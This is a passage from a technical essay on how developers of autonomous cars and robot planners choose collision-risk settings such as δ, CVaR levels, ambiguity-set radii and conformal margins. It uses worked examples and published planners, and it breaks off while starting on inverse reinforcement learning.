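| All 36,000 decisions carry equal risk | Only 20 encounters an hour carry any | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The last row makes the largest difference, a factor of 1,800. The second row is odd because a faster computer lets the car react sooner, yet the calculated limit is stricter.

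A δ of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ is also hard to use in a planner. It allows one collision in 3.6 billion predicted futures, and no car can simulate that many ten times a second, so the planner would have to assume a shape for the distribution of position errors instead. If the errors are normally distributed, the car must keep 6.2 standard deviations away from an obstacle, compared with 1.6 for a δ of 0.05. If the planner then underestimates the standard deviation by 10%, the true collision probability is about forty times δ.

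### The values in published planners

Researchers use values of δ that are millions of times larger. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated driving system that compares many candidate trajectories. It executes the one closest to its first choice among those whose predicted collision risk is at most δ, and applies this limit separately to each decision. For test trajectories that hold a constant speed, δ corresponded to an observed collision risk of about 0.2.

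*Real-Time Tube-Based Non-Gaussian Risk Bounded Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2023) comes closer to the top-down method. The user picks a total risk for the mission and divides it by an estimate of the largest number of planning cycles the mission could take. In the paper's example, a total risk of 0.1 over 100 cycles gives 0.001 per cycle. In *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ono and Williams (2008) plan the depth of an autonomous submarine that should stay near the seabed without hitting it, with a total risk of 0.05 over 100 seconds.

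| Planner | Published value | What it covers | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoSel* | about 0.2 (observed equivalent) | One decision | 0.2 |
| *Real-Time Tube-Based Non-Gaussian Risk Bounded Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* | 0.1 | Up to 100 planning cycles | 0.001 per cycle |
| Ono and Williams | 0.05 | 20 steps of 5 seconds | 0.0025 per step |

Other recent planners apply the limit differently. *U-OBCA* (2026), a planner for vehicles among obstacles, sets a maximum collision probability for each obstacle at each instant, so a car near ten obstacles could face up to ten times the stated risk. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, set one limit, σ, for all obstacles together at each instant. They reject plans whose collision probability exceeds σ, but their formal constraint sets the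 limit at 1 − σ. Taken literally, that constraint would allow a 95% chance of a collision when σ is 0.05.

None of the values in the table comes from a target for deaths or injuries. The submarine's missions last up to 20 hours, but at a risk of 5% in every 100 seconds, it would have an even chance of hitting the seabed within 23 minutes. Ono and Williams also mention a limit of 0.1% as an example. Spread evenly over a 20-hour mission, that limit would allow a risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ in each 100 seconds. The 5% setting suits a demonstration because 100,000 simulated runs can measure a failure rate of a few per cent but not one of 10⁻¹⁰.

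### Why the gap is so wide

A car with a 20% risk of crashing at each of ten decisions a second would crash within one second about 90% of the time. The system in *CoSel* got through 55 of 72 difficult simulated scenarios without a collision. So the limit on a single decision can't be the car's actual risk of crashing during that decision.

Part of the explanation is that plans overlap. Suppose each plan looks four seconds ahead and the car makes a new one every tenth of a second. A pedestrian who might step out four seconds from now appears in 40 successive plans, so dividing by all 36,000 plans in an hour counts the same danger 40 times. Only 900 plans an hour cover separate stretches of time, and dividing by 900 instead raises δ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

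Replanning probably matters more. The car carries out only the first tenth of a second of each plan, then plans again with newer information. Li, Que and colleagues rely on this. Their predictions of other road users' positions are off by 0.5 metres on average over the first two seconds, and by 2 metres at the four-second mark. Near a junction, the possible paths of other road users soon cover much of the road, and a car that had to avoid them all could hardly move. The system therefore accepts a trajectory that conflicts only with unlikely paths, and tests it again at the next step. The observed risk of 0.2 is for trajectories that never react to anything. If the car later avoids 999 in every 1,000 of the conflicts it accepted by braking or steering, δ can rise to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

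If other safety layers, such as an independent emergency brake or the driver behind, prevent 99 of every 100 remaining collisions, δ can rise to 1.1 × 10⁻³, about the share per cycle in the 2023 example. This match is not evidence for that value, because the factors of 1,000 and 100 are invented. A developer who wants to use such factors has to measure them.

Correlated errors complicate both steps. If one misjudged pedestrian makes 40 plans fail together, the probability of failure is close to that of one plan, and the union bound overstates it by a factor of about 40. But the same correlation makes replanning and other layers less protective. If the camera misses a pedestrian, every new plan will leave that pedestrian out, and an emergency brake that uses the same camera won't react either. Multiplying the factors as above is valid only if each is measured on the cases that got past the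 earlier protections.

Approximations inside a planner also make the actual failure rate differ from the risk limit. Serfling and colleagues cite several studies in which robots collided far less often than their chance constraints allowed. In the submarine test, two older methods had the same 5% limit, but one failed less than 0.001% of the time and the other failed 8.5% of the time.

### Sharing risk unequally

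The worked example uses equal shares for convenience. The union bound requires only that the shares add up to no more than the total, and a planner can usually do better with unequal shares. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) calls the task of choosing the shares risk allocation and compares it to dividing a limited resource.

Ono and Williams explain it with a racing car. To limit the chance of hitting a wall, the car keeps a safety margin, and a smaller margin uses up more of the permitted risk. Going near the wall saves a lot of time at a corner but very little on a straight. Suppose the car's position error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre, each metre of margin adds 1 second at the corner and 0.1 seconds on the straight, and the total risk must not exceed 0.02.

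| Risk at corner / on straight | Margin at corner / on straight | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 / 0.010 | 2.33 m / 2.33 m | 2.56 s |
| 0.018 / 0.002 | 2.10 m / 2.88 m | 2.38 s |
| 0.002 / 0.018 | 2.88 m / 2.10 m | 3.09 s |

All three rows satisfy the same limit. The second is the fastest because it takes the risk where risk saves the most time.

The gain is greater when some steps use almost none of their share. Suppose the straight is so wide that the fastest line stays 4 metres from the wall anyway. The risk there is about 0.00003, so nearly all of a 0.01 share is unused. Ono and Williams's method, Iterative Risk Allocation, moves this unused risk to other steps. The algorithm starts with equal shares and plans a path. Wherever the path stays clear of its safety margin, the algorithm cuts that step's share towards the path's actual risk there. It divides the freed risk equally among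 the steps where the path touches the margin, then plans again, and repeats until the plan stops improving. With the setting from the submarine test, which keeps 30% of an unused share in each round, the straight's share falls from 0.01 to 0.003 and then to 0.0009. The corner's margin shrinks from 2.33 metres to 2.12 and then 2.07, and would end at about 2.05.

For the submarine, the objective was the lowest average height above the seabed.

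| Method | Average height | Failure rate (limit 0.05) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation, with uniform shares | 99.3 m | below 0.00001 | 1.9 s |
| Iterative Risk Allocation | 55.2 m | 0.037 | 4.1 s |
| Particle Control, which plans on 20 simulated futures | 51.1 m | 0.085 | 481.2 s |

Particle Control flew lowest but broke the limit, and it took eight minutes to plan 100 seconds of travel. A companion paper by Ono and Williams, *Iterative Risk Allocation*, averaged results over 237 random control problems with the same limit. Their method had a cost of 0.091 and a failure rate of 0.038, while the ellipsoidal method had a cost of 0.350 and a failure rate below 0.00001.

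Ono and Williams acknowledge that the method can stop too early. Once the path touches its margin at every step, no unused share is left to move, but the risk may still be poorly divided. In the racing example with a narrow straight, the path touches both margins from the start, so the algorithm would stop at the first row of the table and never reach the second. Ono and Williams also prove that choosing the shares is a convex problem for linear systems with normally distributed disturbances, a convex cost and a total risk of at most 0.5, so standard methods can find the optimum, though more slowly.

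Later work deals with other weaknesses. The algorithm needs a starting path that satisfies every share, and *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) helps find one by giving unused risk to the steps that exceed their share. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) points out that equal sharing wastes risk on obstacle faces that play no part in the plan. To avoid a square obstacle, a vehicle only has to be on the outer side of one of the obstacle's four faces, so the other three can have a share of zero. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, choose the shares during operation, together with a rule for how the vehicle will correct later disturbances. Without such corrections, predicted uncertainty builds up along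 the plan and makes the vehicle too cautious.

Two problems can arise when a developer applies this to a car with an hourly target. First, limiting the total risk over the planning horizon doesn't limit it over the whole trip. If the planner is allowed a risk of 0.05 over the next few seconds and gets another 0.05 every time it replans, the risk over an hour has no useful limit. The 2023 method avoids this by fixing the number of cycles in advance, but its guarantee ends if the mission runs longer than estimated. Second, an optimiser with an hourly allowance will take risks where they save time, which in a city means at crossings and in gaps between cyclists. A limit on each encounter, in addition to the hourly one, would prevent the worst of this but make the car somewhat slower.

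### Getting a probability out of a CVaR limit

Many planners use CVaR rather than a chance constraint, but a limit on CVaR also limits the probability of a violation. Let g be the required gap to the nearest obstacle minus the actual gap, so that g is positive when the car is too close. If the CVaR of g at tail fraction α is at most zero, then P(g > 0) ≤ α. If that probability were greater than α, every outcome in the worst fraction α would be positive, and so would their average, which is the CVaR. Zeng and Dixit state the same result for rewards, where the signs are reversed.

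Meeting the chance constraint doesn't guarantee meeting the CVaR limit, so replacing the constraint at δ with a CVaR limit makes the car more cautious than the target requires. If g is normally distributed, a chance constraint at 0.05 keeps the average gap 1.64 standard deviations above the required one. A CVaR limit at α = 0.05 keeps it 2.06 standard deviations above, which lowers the true violation probability to about 0.02. However, the problem is easier to solve with a CVaR limit, and the limit accounts for how far the car intrudes on the required gap.

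When CVaR applies to costs and the limit is some number r, the implied probability can be much smaller than α. Suppose a collision costs K, every other outcome costs nothing, and r is less than K. Then requiring CVaR ≤ r means

P(collision) ≤ αr/K.

For the merging car with K = 100, α = 0.1 and r = 5, this allows a collision probability of at most 0.005. A safety target therefore fixes only the product of α and r. To reach 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, the developer could keep α at 0.1 and set r to 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, or set α to 0.05 and r to 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Both settings meet the target, so the target alone is no basis for choosing between them.

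If the planner minimises CVaR and has no limit r, the collision probability it accepts depends on the cost of the alternatives. At α = 0.05, the merging car goes if the probability of a collision is below 0.001, because waiting has a cost of 2. If waiting had a cost of 10, the car would go at any probability below 0.005. The developer therefore cannot guarantee a given collision rate by choosing α without also knowing the cost of waiting in every situation.

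A chance constraint ignores severity, which also weakens the first step of the derivation, where the developer assumed one death per 100 collisions. That ratio changes with the speed the planner chooses. Suppose that one collision in 1,000 is fatal at low speed and one in ten at high speed. Two cars, one slow and one fast, that both use up a δ of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ at every decision would then cause 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, respectively. The developer could more directly limit the expected number of deaths to 2.8 × 10⁻¹² per decision, with a separate estimate of lethality for each predicted impact. This is a limit on an average (α = 1). A target in deaths per hour is also an average, so it gives no reason to add CVaR's extra aversion to rare disasters.

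### Plans that the system later abandons

A developer might avoid sharing and apply one risk measure to the whole mission. With CVaR, this can produce plans that the machine doesn't carry out. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which an agent maximises the average of its worst tenth of outcomes. The agent makes a move that earns a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice. There it can take 0 for certain, or take a gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

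At the start, the worst tenth of missions are those that reach the second choice. The gamble averages 0.7 there, which is better than 0, so the agent plans to gamble. If it reaches that choice, it recalculates with α = 0.1. The worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes average −2, so the agent takes the 0 instead. A developer who reported a mission CVaR of 0.7 would be describing a plan that the agent never follows, because the true CVaR is 0.

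The agent can keep to its plan if it adjusts α along the way. Arriving at the second choice already puts it in the worst tenth of missions, so α must rise from 0.1 to 1 there, and the agent becomes risk-neutral. This adjustment preserves the meaning of the original setting, but it also makes the agent bolder after bad luck. In Gagne and Dayan's simulated grid, an agent gains 3 for reaching a goal on the right, loses 2 for quitting on the left and loses 15 for falling into lava at the bottom. Moves to the right carry twice the risk of slipping downwards. With a mission setting of α = 0.18, an agent that has slipped to the row above the lava keeps going for the goal, whereas an agent that started in that row with the same setting would quit.

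That may be acceptable for a robot that risks only itself, but a car that approaches the next crossing less cautiously after a close call would be hard to defend to the people crossing.

### Caution that compounds

Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying CVaR at each step to the result from the next, which avoids such reversals. They report that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent risk measure has this nested form. But this caution compounds with each step. Suppose a robot takes three independent steps, each with a 10% chance of a loss of 1.

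| Rule | Value |
|---|---|
| Average cost of the mission | 0.3 |
| CVaR of the whole mission, α = 0.1 | 1.29 |
| CVaR applied at every step, α = 0.1 | 3 |

All three steps go wrong in only one mission in a thousand, and that mission has a loss of 3. The planner averages the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, which amounts to averaging the worst thousandth overall. In general, n steps at tail fraction α can be as strict as a single CVaR at αⁿ. With ten decisions a second and α = 0.1, the overall tail fraction is down to 10⁻¹⁰ after one second. To keep it from falling below 5% over 40 steps, α at each step would have to be about 0.93, which looks almost risk-neutral by itself.

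Gagne and Dayan show how this can distort a decision. They add to their example a loss of 5 that occurs only after bad luck at several steps in a row. Its probability is 0.0001 from the start and 0.001 from the second choice. The compounding agent carries the −5 back through each step until it evaluates setting out as if −5 were the likely result, so it accepts a certain loss of 4 instead. The −5 has little effect on the other two approaches. In the grid at α = 0.18, the compounding agent quits at once. An agent that applies the same α to the rest of the mission at every step, without compounding, sets off for the goal and turns back if it slips.

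The same α of 0.18 therefore produces three different behaviours, so a developer who states α also has to state which of these rules it belongs to. Fixed shares of violation probability are easier to relate to an hourly target because they add up, but all the doubts about overlap and correlation still apply to them.

### When the derivation means something

The top-down method is most convincing when the risky decisions are few and distinct, and when the machine commits to each one. A submarine's dive fits this description fairly well, with known disturbances and a mapped seabed. On a road, it is better to set the limit per encounter than per planning cycle. A car that faces 20 serious conflicts an hour can have a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for each, and the limit stays the same if the developer installs a faster processor. The share of collisions that kill should be estimated from the speeds and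 road users involved, and other sources of failure need their own part of the allowance.

Dividing an hourly target by the planner's update rate gives a number without much meaning. The result, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, depends on how fast the computer updates the plan, and it is far smaller than any probability the planner's predictions can distinguish. The calculation also counts the same danger many times. Quoting the result in a safety case would suggest that the risk is known more precisely than it is.

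The calculation is more useful when it starts from δ and works out how much of the predicted risk the rest of the system must account for. A developer who wants δ = 0.001 at each of 36,000 decisions an hour is accepting up to 36 predicted collisions an hour, against a target of 10⁻⁵ real ones. Overlap, replanning and the other safety layers together must account for all but one in 3.6 million of the predicted collisions. Each contribution needs its own evidence. A simulator can supply some of it, for instance by counting how many of the conflicts accepted by the planner were later avoided by the car.

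## Choosing the setting when the system's probabilities may be wrong

A planner with a violation probability δ of 0.001 rejects every plan whose estimated collision probability is above 0.001. If its estimates are a tenth of the true figures, it will accept plans with a true probability of up to 0.01, and nothing inside the planner will reveal the mistake. The developer can either try to improve the estimates or choose a more cautious setting to allow for the error. There are several ways to calculate how much more cautious the setting should be, but all of them need some measure of how wrong the probabilities could be.

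### Predicted and observed collisions

Serfling and colleagues write that nobody had systematically compared predicted with actual collision rates for robots acting on their own predictions. They make the comparison in simulation, where a small wheeled robot drives 36 metres along a corridor full of pedestrians. At each time step, the robot estimates the probability of a collision at the next one. The researchers made it assume too little or too much uncertainty about its own position and about where the pedestrians would go. The table gives the results for the most crowded corridor, with collisions as a percentage of time steps.

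| Assumed uncertainty: pedestrians / own position | Predicted collisions | Observed collisions | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small / too small | 0.09% | 4.82% | 88% |
| Too small / too large | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47% |
| Too large / too small | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95% |
| Too large / too large | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67% |

The prediction is too low in every row, by a factor of about 54 in the first and 2.6 in the third. The first robot's forecasts also barely helped to tell dangerous steps from safe ones. Their average squared error was 0.0472, while a forecast of 4.82% at every step would have had a lower error of 0.0459.

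Part of the gap may come from differing definitions of a collision. The researchers count a collision whenever the robot's centre is within 0.8 metres of a pedestrian's, but the planner's formula, as printed, uses a square that extends only 0.4 metres from the robot's centre in each direction. The circle has about three times the area of the square. This difference could explain most of the gap in the third row, but not a factor of 54.

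The last row is surprising, because a robot that is unsure about everything ought to be careful. Serfling and colleagues attribute the result to "probability dilution". Suppose the model's best estimate puts a pedestrian directly in the robot's path, and they collide if that estimate is right to within half a metre. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the calculated collision probability is 68%. With a standard deviation of 5 metres it is only 8%, so the robot drives on. This explanation is plausible, but the robot may also have been worse at locating itself. Success fell both times the researchers inflated the uncertainty about the robot's own position, which they did by changing a parameter of the program that estimates that position.

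Other planners err in the opposite direction, as the last section mentioned. A developer therefore can't borrow a correction factor from somebody else's planner.

### CVaR as an allowance for understated hazards

CVaR has a second interpretation that connects α to this kind of error. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, build on the identity

CVaR_α(C) = max E[ξC], over weights ξ with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

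Each weight ξ multiplies the probability of one outcome. CVaR at α is therefore the highest average cost possible if the true probability of any outcome could be up to 1/α times the model's estimate. For the merging car at α = 0.1, the largest permitted weight is 10. Applying it to the collision raises that probability from 0.01 to 0.1, so the probability of a clean merge falls from 0.99 to 0.9. The average cost is then 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals the tail average.

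This suggests setting α to 1/k if the model could understate a hazard by a factor of at most k. On the slip road, where the critical value of α is 0.5, the car should therefore wait if the true collision probability could be more than twice the estimate. Even a developer who cares only about the average outcome would choose an α below 1 if they distrusted the model.

The rule gives an α of about 0.019 for the overconfident robot in the first row. In the quietest corridor, the same robot understated collisions by a factor of about 28, which gives an α of 0.036. Both factors are averages over many steps. The rule requires the largest understatement of a single hazard, which must be bigger.

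Chow and colleagues extend the identity to whole sequences of decisions. The factors at successive steps multiply, and their product along any possible trip must not exceed 1/α, so the full factor cannot apply at every step. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same whole-trip limit to train robots against modelling errors. With this limit, k has to cover the model's combined error over a trip. Suppose a crash requires a pedestrian to step out, a van to block the swerve and the road to be slippery, and the model gives each one half its true probability. It then understates the probability of the crash by a factor of eight, so α has to be 0.125. If the planner instead applies CVaR separately at every step, the full factor is available every time, which is the compounding described in the last section.

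The rule fails for events that the model gives zero probability, such as a collision with the missed motorcycle from the first section, because ten times zero is zero. Chow and colleagues' equations show that even as α approaches 0, the planner considers only next states with a nonzero probability in the model.

Their main experiment falls into this gap, though they present it as a test of robustness to modelling errors. A simulated vehicle used a map to cross a grid with 80 obstacles. The researchers moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5, without changing the map. Over 400 runs, the risk-neutral vehicle failed more than 120 times. A vehicle with α = 0.11 failed 5 times, and its routes had a cost about 4% higher. The identity does not explain this impressive result, because the vehicle's map gives a free cell zero probability of containing an obstacle, and multiplying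 zero by any factor still gives zero. The cautious vehicle probably survived because it kept further from the obstacles it knew about.

There are other reasons to doubt that α can be calculated from the size of an error alone. The running robot of Singh and colleagues probably did best at a nearly neutral α of about 0.9, but a two-legged walker with the same kind of random noise in its motor commands did best at 0.5. A very small α also discards information about how likely each hazard is. At 0.01 or below, the merging car acts as if a collision were certain, as it would for any hazard with an estimated probability of 1% or more.

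### θ as a penalty on departing from the model

The entropic measure has a similar interpretation. Let q be the model's distribution and p some other one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average of ln(p/q) under p, and it is zero when the two agree. Then

(1/θ)·ln E_q[exp(θC)] = max over p of { E_p[C] − KL(p‖q)/θ }.

An imaginary opponent chooses the probabilities that maximize the average cost minus a penalty for departing from the model. A larger θ reduces the penalty for a given departure. In the slip road example with θ = 0.02, the opponent raises the collision probability from 0.01 to 0.069. The average cost is then 6.95 and the penalty is 3.85, and the difference is the 3.10 from the first section.

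*RAT iLQR* (Nishimura, Mehr and colleagues, 2020) uses this to let the planner choose θ. The developer supplies a bound d on the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The worst average cost within that bound equals the minimum over θ of the entropic measure plus d/θ, and the planner uses the θ that gives this minimum. The merging car waits when d is above 0.0039, because the collision probability could then exceed 0.02. Doubling every cost halves the resulting θ but doesn't change the decision, so d doesn't depend on the units of cost, which make θ hard to interpret. However, the same d allows smaller probabilities to rise by a larger factor. If it lets a probability of 0.01 double, it lets one of 0.001 rise nearly fivefold.

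The test simulates a robot whose path crosses a pedestrian's. The robot models the pedestrian's motion as a simple bell curve, but the true motion has several likely directions. In 30 runs, the robust planner had no collisions and a risk-neutral planner had one, a difference too small to mean much. Comparing the calculated θ with the largest θ that the planner could compute is more informative. Both settings avoided every collision, but the calculated θ kept the robot closer to its intended path, with a tracking error 16 to 39% lower.

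The bound d is hard to obtain. Nishimura and colleagues calculated it from the true distribution, which a developer doesn't have, and they assume that a separate module would estimate it in practice. Their largest value was 32.02. A bound that high allows for an event being certain to happen when the model gives it a probability of one in 80 trillion, so it is hard to see how anyone would arrive at such a number by judgement.

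### Ambiguity sets and their radius

Both interpretations are cases of distributionally robust planning. The planner defines a set of distributions that might be true, called an ambiguity set, and picks the action whose worst average cost (or worst collision probability) over the set is lowest. This adds another setting to choose, the size of the set. According to Xie and colleagues, a set that is too large can produce a policy that underperforms everywhere, and one that is too small may not contain the environment the robot encounters.

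Many recent methods measure the size with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Under this measure, unlike the KL divergence, the opponent can put probability on outcomes to which the model gave none. Suppose the car has records of 100 merges, each with exactly 2 metres to spare. The recorded collision rate is zero, and so is the CVaR of the collision cost at every α. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.05 metres, the opponent can move 2.5% of the cases by 2 metres, which gives a collision probability of 0.025 and an average cost of 2.5. The car waits if the radius is above 0.04 metres.

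According to *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Ho and colleagues, 2026), earlier planners of the same type, which build a path from random samples, all seem to treat the radius as a tuning parameter. Tuning it means running sweeps again, with all their problems. Other methods calculate the radius.

| Method | What the developer still chooses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
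| Concentration bound: a theorem on how far a sample can lie from the truth | Confidence that the set contains the truth | Needs assumptions about the unknown distribution |
| Bootstrap: redraw samples from the data and measure how far they stray | Confidence level | Redrawn samples contain only recorded events |
| Learned radius: train a model to predict it, then correct it on fresh data | Share of cases the set should cover | Better coverage need not mean better decisions |

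*Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) takes the first approach. Gracia and colleagues also compute a radius with a guarantee, from recorded trajectories, for robots with linear or linearisable dynamics. Such guarantees need a lot of data. In six dimensions (three of position and three of velocity, say), halving the radius takes roughly 64 times as many samples. Gracia and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by learning several sets of lower dimension instead of one large set. Their user still has to supply a safety probability for each step and a confidence for the whole trajectory, so δ still has to be chosen. The calculated radius only makes it more credible that the planner complies with δ.

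*On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) uses the bootstrap. It limits the KL divergence as well as the Wasserstein distance, because rare extreme events can make a purely Wasserstein-based plan far too cautious. Using both limits makes the planning problem much harder to solve. Guo's *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tests learned radii on stock-ordering and investment problems, and finds that they can improve reliability but don't automatically give smaller sets or better decisions. Learned radii may have the same limitation when used in a car.

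### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction measures how wrong a system's past predictions have been and adds a margin to new ones, without modelling the whole probability distribution. For example, a car that predicts where pedestrians will walk can measure how far they ended up from where it predicted, then use those errors to set a margin around its next predictions.

1. The developer records encounters that played no part in training the prediction model.
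2. For each encounter, the developer notes the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position over the next few seconds. Suppose nine encounters give errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.1 metres.
3. For a permitted failure rate δ, the developer takes the error at rank (9 + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With δ = 0.2 that is the eighth smallest, 1.2 metres.
4. The car draws a circle with a radius of 1.2 metres around each predicted position of a new pedestrian.
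5. The planner considers only paths that stay outside the circles.

The method works because the error in a tenth encounter from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the ten. The chance that it is no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine recorded errors is therefore at least 8 in 10. This holds for any distribution of errors and any prediction model, as long as the encounters are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A bad model produces large circles, and if they leave no path, the car stops.

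The developer still has to choose δ, and small values need a lot of data. At δ = 0.1 the rank is 9 and the radius jumps to 2.1 metres. At δ = 0.05 the rank is 10, but there is no tenth error. Setting δ to the 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter from the last section would require about two million recorded encounters.

### An average guarantee

The 80% is an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have recorded. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this average from a guarantee for the set actually recorded, which can hold only with some stated confidence. With nine encounters, there is a 44% chance that the eighth-smallest error covers fewer than 80% of future encounters, and a 20% chance that it covers fewer than 70%. Using the largest error, 2.1 metres, reduces the chance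 of covering fewer than 80% to 13%.

That jump from 1.2 to 2.1 metres illustrates a weakness that Long and colleagues identified. Conformal prediction increases the confidence level by moving to a higher-ranked error, which can overshoot where the recorded errors are sparse, as they usually are among the largest. A Wasserstein method instead adds a distance to the error at the original rank, and a well-chosen distance may avoid the overshoot. But choosing the distance well requires knowing the distribution, which is unknown.

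The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. Suppose 90% of encounters are with adults and 10% with children, who move less predictably. Circles that cover 85% of the adults and 35% of the children meet the 80% target. No method can in general guarantee the target for every situation without assumptions about the distribution. Long and colleagues note that useful guarantees are possible for a restricted choice of groups. The developer could therefore calibrate separately for children, given enough recorded encounters with them, but someone has to decide which groups to treat separately.

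### When conditions change

If the car moves to a city where people cross differently, the new encounters are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones and the guarantee doesn't hold. The developer can restore it by assuming a limit on the change. If up to 5% of encounters may be of an entirely new kind, the circles must cover 85% of the old kind to keep 80% overall, so the radius in the example becomes the ninth error, 2.1 metres. If instead every error may grow by up to 0.3 metres, the radius becomes 1.5 metres. *When Environments Shift* (2026) enlarges its regions in a similar way and reports valid coverage under several shifts in a simulator. But the limit on the change is another number that the developer can't get from the calibration data, because they come from before the change.

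The car can also cause the shift. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because a new driving policy changes how pedestrians behave, so errors recorded under the old policy no longer apply. A car that keeps larger margins may encourage people to step out in front of it.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) proposes recalibrating repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that the car needs a margin of 1 metre plus a quarter of its current margin. A car that starts with none moves to 1 metre, then 1.25, then 1.31, and settles at 1.33. Its margin is too small in every round before that. If pedestrians reacted so strongly that each extra metre of margin required more than one further metre, the process would never settle. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same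 criticism of iterative calibration in general, which guarantees convergence only if such reactions are weak enough and doesn't guarantee coverage after each update. It adds that another method, which adjusts its thresholds during operation, guarantees only the long-run average of failures. Under that guarantee, a car could meet a 10% average by failing constantly during one month in ten.

Its remedy, like the 2025 paper's, is to bound how much the errors can change when the policy changes. This gives a guarantee at each update if the bound is right. The developer would have to find the bound for pedestrians by experiment.

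### Should chance and ignorance have separate settings?

Some uncertainty comes from chance and would remain even if the model were perfect, because a tyre may burst or a driver may sneeze. The rest comes from ignorance, which more data could remove. Technical papers call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Many planners apply one risk setting to both. Enwerem and colleagues, for example, estimate the distribution of safety costs by smoothing a limited number of samples. They observe that the result contains both kinds of uncertainty, and they apply a single CVaR level to it.

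A good objection to this comes from comparing two slip roads. On the first, long experience shows that 1% of merges end in a collision. On the second, the collision rate is either 0.1%, with probability 0.9, or 9.1%, with probability 0.1, and nobody knows which. The chance of a collision in the next merge is 1% on both roads, so a planner that applies CVaR to a single merge treats them identically at every α.

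The two roads are very different for a fleet. Over 10,000 merges, the fleet would have about 100 collisions on the first road, and either about 10 or about 910 on the second. Random variation averages out over many cars, but the error from a wrong model doesn't, because every car has the same model. A short test programme would also show which collision rate is right for the second road, but it would achieve nothing on the first.

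SIRSA, the method that Xie and colleagues tested on peg insertion, separates the two by averaging over chance within each possible environment and then applying CVaR across the environments. With α = 0.1, this car merges on the first road, where the average cost is 1, and waits on the second, where the average cost over the worst tenth of the possibilities is 9.1.

Defenders of a single setting have a partial answer. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) treats the unknown model as another source of uncertainty for the planner. It proves that CVaR of the total cost is then the expected cost when the odds of each candidate model and of the events within it are distorted in the worst possible way, with a single limit of 1/α on the two distortions combined. A single α therefore does respond to ignorance about the model if the total covers many merges.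 At α = 0.1 over 10,000 merges, the tail average is about 118 collisions on the first road and 910 on the second. The single setting failed to distinguish the roads because it was applied to one merge at a time, which is how most planners apply it.

It can also be hard to tell whether uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance. If a system's camera shows only a pedestrian's silhouette, whether the pedestrian will step out is a matter of chance given that image, but the developer could regard the uncertainty as partly ignorance because a better camera could reduce it.

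Still, how much chance of harm to accept is a value judgement, while the possible error in the model is a factual matter that testing can narrow. A developer using CVaR can record the two separately even if the planner uses a single number, because that number is the α chosen for accepted risk divided by the largest factor by which the true probabilities might exceed the estimates. If the chosen α is 0.8 and the true probabilities could be up to four times the estimates, the planner uses 0.8/4 = 0.2, and the merging car waits. If further testing shows that the true probabilities are at most 1.25 times the estimates, the planner's α rises to 0.8/1.25 = 0.64 and the car goes, although nobody has become more tolerant of collisions. A developer who had recorded only the 0.2 would have no basis for that change.

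## Taking the setting from people's choices and stated preferences

The developer in the last example could choose α, the accepted-risk setting of 0.8, by watching how other people drive or by asking them what they want. Economists call the results revealed and stated preferences. For road risk the two disagree widely, and neither directly gives a value of α.

### Inferring a risk measure from driving

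Inverse reinforcement learning takes records of what a person did, assumes that each action was the best one by that person's own standards, and calculates which costs would make this true. The usual version also assumes that people minimise average cost, so it can explain caution only by high costs. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) drops the average-cost assumption and infers the person's risk measure as well as their costs.

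Suppose a driver on the slip road assigns a cost of 100 to a collision and 2 to waiting, and minimises CVaR at an unknown α. The driver waits when the collision probability is 0.01, so α is below 0.5. The driver merges when it is 0.005, so α is above 0.25. The driver waits when it is 0.008, so α is below 0.4. Together, these three choices show that α is between 0.25 and 0.4.

Singh and colleagues' method narrows down the possibilities in the same way, but it assumes only that the risk measure satisfies the first four of Majumdar and Pavone's axioms, not that it is CVaR. Any such measure is the highest average cost over some set of probability distributions, so the task is to find that set. For a single decision with known costs, the method has four steps.

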